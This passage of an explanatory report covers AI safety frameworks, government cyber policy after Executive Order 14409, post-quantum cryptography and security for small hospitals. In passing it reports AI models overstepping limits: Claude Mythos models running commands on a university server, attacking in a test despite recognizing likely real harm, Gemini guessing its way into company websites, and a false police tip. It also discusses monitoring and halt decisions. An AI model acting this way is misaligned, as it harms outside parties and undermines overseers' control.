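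The freeze did not completely solve the problem. Human reviewers dismissed some automated warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. Anthropic suspects the remaining flaws contributed to the July incidents.

### Promises to stop

AI companies' best-known plans are their published safety frameworks. Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. These began as conditional plans: if a model reaches a specified level of dangerous ability, the company must have specified safeguards in place before continuing.

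A company can write a conditional plan without predicting when a danger will arrive. It can also choose its safeguards before it has a finished model to sell and a competitor about to release one. But a model may reach the plan's threshold just when stopping is most expensive, and the company can change its own plan.

Anthropic rewrote its safety plan in February 2026, removing its commitment to halt development if its models outpaced its safety procedures (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). The company argued that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) instead sets out industry-wide recommendations, a roadmap for the company's own safety work, and regular risk reports, with provisions for outside review. By July 8 the policy had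 reached version 3.4.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. The research organization GovAI is more favorable in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, arguing that being honest about constraints is better than making commitments a company would not keep. It also values the roadmap and risk reports, though both still rely largely on Anthropic's self-reporting. GovAI worries most that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

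GovAI is right that a promise nobody intends to keep is harmful. Like the oil companies' cleanup plan in Alaska, it reassures people who might otherwise demand real protection. But that argument supports removing the promise only if Anthropic would have broken it, and nobody can now find out whether it would have. A promise to stop also gives employees and outsiders something definite to cite when managers want to continue. A roadmap of goals is less useful for that, because a company can miss a goal and carry on.

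Anthropic has since paused some work without any such promise. After the July incidents, it stopped outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and it paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. These pauses disrupted the company much less than halting development would. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were both delaying some training or releases, "but neither is stopping". In August, Anthropic called for a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to slow down. This call is consistent with the reason it gave in February, but until competitors agree, the company has no fixed point at which it must stop alone.

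### How OpenAI's "Critical" trigger worked

OpenAI's framework had its hardest test in August and September 2026. The company's tests of Astra, a then-unreleased model, showed large advances in programming and cybersecurity. OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber ability, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and slowed the release.

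On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the "Critical" rating, which the company had never given to a model before. The rating means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Two days later, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) said the company had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions.

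Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI's protections for Astra included monitoring, stricter isolation and encryption of checkpoints (saved copies of the model). OpenAI also restricted access to the model's most powerful cyber tools.

The trigger therefore led OpenAI to act when it could not rule out the danger, about three weeks before it was sure. A hospital that waits for CISA to confirm that attackers are using a flaw has a much slower trigger. Acting on suspicion leads to more false alarms, but delaying a product by a few weeks because of one is usually tolerable.

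However, the trigger did not stop the release. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, summarizes the framework as barring the deployment of any model rated "critical". In September OpenAI described the rating as requiring stronger safeguards during development and before release. The two descriptions may differ partly because they define the rating differently, since OpenAI's first framework rated risk both before and after safeguards. Even so, anyone who read the older rule as a promise never to release such a model would have been surprised.

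OpenAI also decided for itself whether Astra had reached the threshold and whether the new safeguards were good enough. The model's later success against AISI's hardened network supports the rating but isn't evidence of how well the safeguards work, because AISI had switched them off. OpenAI released the model two days after the rating, which could mean that it had prepared well, which is the purpose of a trigger, or that it had already settled on a date.

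Customers also need to plan for interruptions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may mistake legitimate work for misuse, even when the work has nothing to do with security. In ChatGPT, a user may be able to review the action, but if a company's own software is calling the model, the task stops. Our hospital's booking agent could stop after moving 60 of 200 appointments, and someone would have to know which ones it had moved.

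### The time that Project Glasswing bought

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of organizations instead of the public. This staged release was meant to allow time to adapt before access widened.

If everyone gets a new model on the same day, an attacker needs to find only one flaw, while defenders have to find and repair many. A buffer lets defenders repair some flaws before attackers get a similar model, so attackers cannot use those flaws against up-to-date systems. It also helps if nobody yet knows how dangerous the model is, because the first users can find out.

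Anthropic chose when to start the buffer but could not control how long it would last. OpenAI broadly released GPT-6 Astra, with safeguards, about five months after Glasswing began. If open-weight models followed Mythos Preview by the four to seven months that AISI had measured for earlier models, they would have matched it between August and November. The NCSC has seen a rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, many of them using cheap open models, which fits that estimate. But it also said the attackers were using familiar weaknesses, which a search for unknown flaws would not have fixed.

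Organizations used the time unevenly. Some large vendors greatly increased their repairs, but by the end of November Anthropic could confirm patches for only 629 of the 5,087 flaws it had identified in open-source projects. At that pace, about 80 a month since April, patching the other 4,458 would take more than four years. The true pace is probably better, since maintainers may have received many of the reports only recently. Even at three times the pace, the work would continue for more than a year after the buffer ended.

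More searching would not have helped much, because a buffer has to be long enough for several steps in sequence. Suppose defenders take 30 days to find a flaw, 60 to check the report and get it to the right person, and 20 to write and release a patch. A hospital then takes 43 days to install it, the median in Verizon's study. The total is 153 days, slightly more than the five months before Astra's release. Halving the search time would save 15 days, while halving the checking time would save 30 and halving the hospital's delay would save about 21. A developer that wants to make good use of a buffer should therefore pay for people to check reports and help with installation, and arrange this before sending thousands of findings.

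Limiting access also doesn't control how a model behaves inside the company that built it. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because of what outsiders might do with it, yet the model ran commands on a university's server during Anthropic's own use. A buffer gives other institutions time to prepare for attackers, but the developer has to control its own agents from the first day.

### Measures that can start tonight, and decisions that cannot wait for an incident

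Developers can take many precautions without a long debate. Anthropic now asks outside testers to keep cyber evaluations off the internet by default, to check the sandbox before each evaluation, and to monitor every run as it happens. It also asks them to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of telling a model that it has no access. If a model is told it has no access and that is false, it may conclude that the real websites it can see are part of a simulation.

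Each of these measures leads to a question that engineers cannot settle alone:

| Measure that can start at once | Decision it requires |
|---|---|
| Block internet access in tests | Who may allow an exception |
| Check every run automatically | Who may dismiss a warning |
| Stop a run that breaks its limits | Who may halt a whole model, and on what evidence |
| Report incidents to the people affected | How soon, and with how much still unknown |

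Reviewers wrongly dismissed warnings about training environments, which shows why the second decision matters. Anthropic has since begun tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. It might have done this earlier if the person responsible for the environments had needed someone else's agreement to keep using one that a monitor had flagged.

Developers have also been slow to report incidents. Anthropic told the police about the false tip nine days after discovering it. The company says it shared the finding as soon as it had finished its technical review. Waiting for a review may be reasonable after a complicated break-in, but the police needed only one sentence to find the tip and make sure that no detective was working on it. According to Bot Mutiny, Google did not disclose that its Gemini model had guessed its way into three companies' websites in May until a newspaper asked. A developer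 could write a rule in an afternoon that requires it to warn anyone affected within two days and send the analysis later.

Deciding who may halt a model is harder. In June the US government restricted access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over security concerns (OECD, *US Government Restricts Access to Anthropic's Advanced AI Models Over Security Concerns*, 2026). A hospital that relied on either model could have lost access through a decision that neither it nor Anthropic made. Inside a company, the person with the authority to halt a model should probably not have a bonus that depends on releasing it, and needs a deputy who can act at night.

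The evidence that would justify a halt should also be agreed in advance, because people can explain away almost any single result. In September, Anthropic described an experiment in which researchers edited a transcript from one of the summer's incidents to strengthen the signs that the setting was real. Claude Mythos 5 attacked anyway, though it recognized that real harm was more likely. Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. The October report then described less serious misbehavior during a statistics project. Both judgments could be correct, but Anthropic made them after seeing the results and with products to protect. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight group, called for independent verification in response to the October disclosures. Anthropic says it plans to work with METR on an independent review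 of the summer's incidents. That review would be more useful if the company first wrote down which findings would make it withdraw a model.

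## Government safety programs

An AI developer can order its own staff to change how they test a model, but a government has to divide safety work among many agencies and doesn't own most of the systems it wants to protect. In 2026 the US government ordered quick defensive work against AI attackers and sped up a long-planned replacement of the encryption that protects most digital communication.

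### What Executive Order 14409 required

President Trump signed the order on June 2, 2026. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) divides it into nine tasks, eight of which had deadlines:

| Deadline | Task | Lead agency |
|---|---|---|
| July 2 | Give priority to defending national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems |
| July 2 | Do the same for military systems | Defense Department |
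| July 2 | Issue directives to civilian agencies and extend security tools to states, local authorities and critical infrastructure | CISA |
| July 2 | Form a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches | Treasury |
| July 2 | Look for grant money for AI tools that detect flaws | White House budget office |
| August 1 | Create a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities | National Security Agency (NSA) |
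| August 1 | Design a voluntary system for giving the government early access to the most capable models | Treasury |
| August 1 | Expand the hiring of security specialists | Office of Personnel Management |

The ninth task, prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, had no deadline.

CISA issued its patching directive on June 10, 22 days before its deadline for directives. The other tasks are harder to check. The order (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026) tells two of the agencies to take "appropriate and expeditious action", which could mean almost anything. The test of models is classified, and no agency has to announce that it has finished. GAO could check 13 requirements of President Biden's 2023 order because they were more specific.

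Most of the tasks due in July were meant to defend systems immediately, while those due in August would help the government make better decisions later. The order provided no new money for either, and the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funding for the clearinghouse, according to the Congressional Research Service. The clearinghouse is a poor place to save money, because checking flaws and getting patches to users now takes longer than finding them.

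Under the voluntary system, a developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. In the earlier example of a 153-day repair process, 30 days was only enough to find a flaw. The government could use the time to prepare a warning, but few hospitals would have installed a patch by then. Developers can refuse to take part, since the order rules out compulsory licensing. But the government had other ways to compel them, and that same month it made Anthropic suspend access to its most capable models.

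### A small center with a long list of tasks

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation does similar work to Britain's AISI. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025 the department made the center the AI industry's main contact for government testing. It also asked the center to lead unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and to assess foreign models.

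Congress has given the center little money for such a broad job. The spending law for 2024 allowed the center's predecessor up to $10 million. AISI needed five months and outside help to build Zero Energy, and two models then solved it within weeks of each other's release. A center with a small budget would struggle to keep even its cyber tests hard enough, and it has to hire from the same small pool of experts as the AI companies.

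Executive Order 14409 did not solve this problem. It had the NSA's director decide which models are dangerous enough for special treatment, and gave NIST only a consulting role. This is a reasonable choice for cyber tests, because the NSA has long experience with computer attacks, but a hospital cannot use classified results to decide which agent to buy. The Congressional Research Service also notes that the order leaves unclear what resources are available for technical work such as benchmarking.

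### Stopping an intruder within hours

On November 30, CISA warned organizations about agentic offensive frameworks, programs that use AI agents to carry out parts of an attack. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. CISA would not say how many federal agencies were affected, according to *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026). Canadian officials described cases in which attackers gained privileged access to a target's cloud systems less than three hours after choosing the target.

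Patching quickly may still prevent such an attack. But once the attacker is inside, a three-day patching deadline is far too long, and somebody has to contain the intrusion, for example by disconnecting a server or disabling an account.

CISA lists ten actions that organizations should take immediately. Five reduce exposure in familiar ways, such as patching and dividing networks. Two improve detection, partly through monitoring for sudden bursts of activity and disabled security tools. The other three prepare people to respond, and one of these is to choose staff who may carry out "preapproved and tested containment actions".

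Our hospital could authorize its night manager and the engineer on call to disconnect the booking server without asking anyone else. It should test disconnecting the server on a quiet Sunday first, in case laboratory results pass through it too. This would take a few hours of planning and one short outage. CISA's alert sets no deadline for this work, though, so federal agencies have binding deadlines for patches but only advice about rehearsing containment.

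Organizations may also need to contain their own agents. In October, NIST, CISA and the NSA published ten voluntary practices for preparing for, handling and reporting incidents in which an agent goes wrong (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*).

### When a human has to approve

GAO says in its November assessment that the government is "still not operating at a pace commensurate with evolving cybersecurity threats". Yet of its 16 policy options, seven are about governing AI tools and only one is about applying basic security practices better. That balance makes sense for an assessment of AI, but an agency that read the options as a list of priorities might spend too little on basic repairs.

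Two of the options would slow AI tools down. One would require a person to authorize any consequential security action that an AI tool starts, and the other would restrict autonomous AI in important functions until someone had certified it. Sam Rubin of Palo Alto Networks gave Congress the opposite advice on December 2. He said humans could not detect and respond to attacks alone because there was too much data moving too fast, and he wanted security teams to use AI that does both autonomously. His company sells such tools, but the Canadian cases support his point about speed.

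Approving emergency actions in advance, as Aspen Digital suggests, can satisfy both sides when a false alarm would do little harm. Advance approval would be reckless for the systems that run intensive care, because disconnecting them by mistake might hurt more people than an attack would.

GAO also suggests a fallback for critical security functions, such as simple rule-based tools or manual procedures, in case an AI tool fails. A hospital would be wise to have one. Experts told GAO there are no widely accepted criteria for judging how well generative AI attacks or defends, so the hospital cannot reliably compare vendors' products.

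### What the Institute for Security and Technology told Congress

Rubin was speaking at a House hearing on AI-related attacks. Nicholas Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit, also testified. In *Upheaval, Action, Leadership*, Leiserson (2026) used three recent attacks and a technology outage to argue that Congress must "shore up our institutions".

One of Leiserson's main concerns was that the government does not hear about enough attacks. Congress passed a law in 2022 to make operators of critical infrastructure report serious incidents to CISA. White reports in *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents* that Leiserson warned that, until the government implements the law, private companies' incidents might be reported only "in some soda straw way". Without those reports, officials cannot tell whether several hospitals have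 had the same kind of break-in, or warn other hospitals about it.

Representative Eric Burlison doubted that new rules would help, asking how effective a regulation could be if it took two or three years to develop while the technology changed completely (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). The reporting law is more than four years old, which supports his complaint about delay. But a duty to report break-ins does not go out of date when a new model appears, so the government should put such laws into practice sooner.

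Burlison would rather use existing laws first. One, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization. As Johnson points out, in many of this year's incidents no human had asked the agent to break in, so prosecutors would struggle to prove intent. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who also favors using existing laws, noted that people had still designed the tests and issued the credentials, and he thinks the law can require them to take reasonable care. That would cover careless testing without new rules for each kind of model, though courts might need years to decide what counts as reasonable.

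### Replacing encryption before it fails

The clearest example of planning first is the move to encryption that quantum computers cannot break. When a patient opens our hospital's booking page, the browser and the server use public-key cryptography to agree on a secret key and verify identities. The security of this method depends on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a useful time. A large enough quantum computer could, so governments want to switch to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different problems.

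They cannot safely wait for such a computer to exist. Adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later, according to NSA (2026). A rule from the cryptographer Michele Mosca shows how early an organization has to start. Let *x* be the number of years its data must stay secret, *y* the years it needs to replace its encryption, and *z* the years until a suitable quantum computer arrives. The organization is already late if

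*x* + *y* > *z*

Suppose our hospital must keep patient records secret for 30 years and needs 4 years to switch. If the computer arrives in 20 years, records that the hospital sends just before it finishes switching will be readable 30 + 4 − 20 = 14 years too early. Switching tomorrow would protect records sent afterward, but not those that someone has already copied.

The NSA advises organizations to inventory where they use cryptography, assess the risks, and then triage. The agency prioritizes parts that are hard to change later, such as the signatures a device uses to check that its built-in software is genuine. A hospital might use a scanner for 15 years, and if those checks are built into the hardware, the hospital may have to replace the machine to replace the cryptography.

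An executive order this year moved the deadline for federal agencies to finish switching to quantum-resistant encryption from 2035 to 2030, according to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. From January 1, 2027, new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms. This rule is a good compromise between planning and acting now, because it stops agencies from buying more vulnerable equipment while they work out how to replace what they already have.

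Progress is less impressive. Thirty days before the purchasing deadline, the NSA was still telling system owners to begin with an inventory. The Equifax breach shows why owners cannot skip that step.

### HAWK and the value of replaceable parts

Planners expected quantum computers to threaten the old encryption. In 2026, AI models also began finding weaknesses in its possible replacements.

HAWK was a method for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a program. It was a candidate for a US post-quantum standard and had survived two years of expert review. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

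Breaking a 128-bit key takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, and breaking a 64-bit key takes about 2⁶⁴. Halving the key's strength in this case divides the attacker's work by 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion.

HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. Nobody had deployed it, so no equipment needed replacing. If manufacturers had already built HAWK into hospital scanners, replacing them could have taken years. The case supports testing new schemes hard before adopting them, and AI has made such testing much cheaper. It also shows that two years of expert review is not enough to justify building a scheme permanently into a machine.

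A second discovery concerned ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards that organizations are already adopting. On November 30, Anthropic published results from unreleased Claude models that slightly weaken the mathematics behind both (Otto, 2026, *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*). Computers use ML-KEM to agree on secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures. Both standards rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

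The new attack is not a practical threat today. It would need a large quantum computer and far more computation than the best earlier attacks, according to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Cryptographers worry that longer keys would add less security than they had believed, and that researchers will probably improve the attack.

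The Cryptography Incident Review Group advises institutions such as hospitals against waiting for better standards, because a quantum computer could break the existing systems with far fewer resources than the new attack needs. It recommends continuing the transition but designing systems so that engineers can replace a scheme quickly. This approach, called cryptographic agility, has option value.

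The group also encourages hybrids, which combine schemes so that an attacker has to break all of them. If each of two schemes had a 10% chance of failing within ten years, and the failures were independent, the chance of both failing would be 1%. The schemes need to rest on different mathematics, because a single discovery might break two lattice schemes, and the chance of both failing could then be close to 10%.

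The NSA points out that agile devices need spare memory and processing power for algorithms that may not exist yet. Engineers also have to make sure that attackers cannot trick a device into using an old, weak scheme that it still supports. The extra hardware and engineering are easier to justify for a scanner that will run until 2042 than for a laptop the hospital will replace in four years.

### Choosing what to harden

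A government that cannot protect everything needs a way to choose what to protect. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) uses indicators to measure how vulnerable a society is to harm from AI, how well it can cope during an incident, and how well it can adapt. A 2026 extension applies the approach to companies that deploy agents. For a company, vulnerability might include the systems its agents can reach, coping might include how quickly staff can stop an agent, and adapting might include whether managers change an agent's permissions after a mistake.

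In an invented example, a health ministry uses such scores to rate two hospitals from 0 to 10, where a higher number means a bigger problem.

| | City hospital | Rural hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 8 | 4 |
| Difficulty coping | 2 | 9 |
| Difficulty adapting | 3 | 8 |
| Average with equal weights | 4.3 | 7.0 |
| Average if vulnerability counts for 80% | 6.9 | 4.9 |

The rural hospital comes first if the three scores count equally, but the city hospital comes first if vulnerability counts for 80% of the average. The separate scores are more useful than either average because they show that the city hospital needs to take systems off the internet, while the rural one needs people who can respond to an attack.

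Researchers have not yet shown that organizations with worse scores on the framework suffer more harm, or which weights best predict that harm. The pandemic preparedness index also combined many sensible indicators, but its relationship with deaths changed with the date and source of the figures. Companies that score themselves have an additional reason to be generous. A ministry could test the framework by having outsiders score 100 hospitals now, then comparing the scores with the days of service each hospital loses to attacks and faulty agents over the next two years.

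### Organizations with a handful of staff

Louis Eichenbaum of the security company ColorTokens says in Zurier (2026), *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*, that a rural hospital or local water utility may have only a few IT staff and nobody watching for alerts at night. Advice to patch faster does not add staff, and planning first takes time from the employees who do the patching.

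Our hospital cannot monitor its own network because keeping one person on watch at all times would take more people than its entire security team. Covering the 168 hours in a week takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or about five allowing for holidays and sick leave. If ten small hospitals shared the post, each would pay for half a full-time employee.

Eichenbaum wants the federal government to help fund shared monitoring of this kind and regional teams that respond to attacks. Harry Thomas of the security company Frenos proposes something similar and adds that a utility employee who gets an alert at 2 a.m. may not know what they can disconnect without cutting off the water. Both work for companies that could benefit from the spending. But Leiserson, who works for a nonprofit, also told Congress that the government "needs to stand in" for organizations that lack the resources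 to respond.

Executive Order 14409 calls for easier access to security tools, including advanced AI models, for organizations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. But these tools are of limited use to a hospital with no staff to run them, and the order doesn't make clear how the government will pay for the expanded services. Hiring will probably also get harder. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security expects demand for experienced staff, and their pay, to rise sharply over the next few months.

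Shared help also works less well when many hospitals are attacked at once, which matters more against AI agents. A regional team can be small if its hospitals suffer attacks at different times. But if a team serves ten hospitals and can handle two incidents at once, and one agent-led campaign hits six of them on the same night, four will have to wait. Greig reports that security firms that respond to break-ins told Reuters they had seen 30% to 100% more break-ins over the past month than a year earlier, so these firms may have little spare capacity.

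The government would therefore have to pay for more responders than a normal month requires, as a fire service does. The hospital would still need some preparation, because a responder from another county will not know which server carries the laboratory results. One employee could write that down in an afternoon, along with the phone number of the person authorized to switch the server off.
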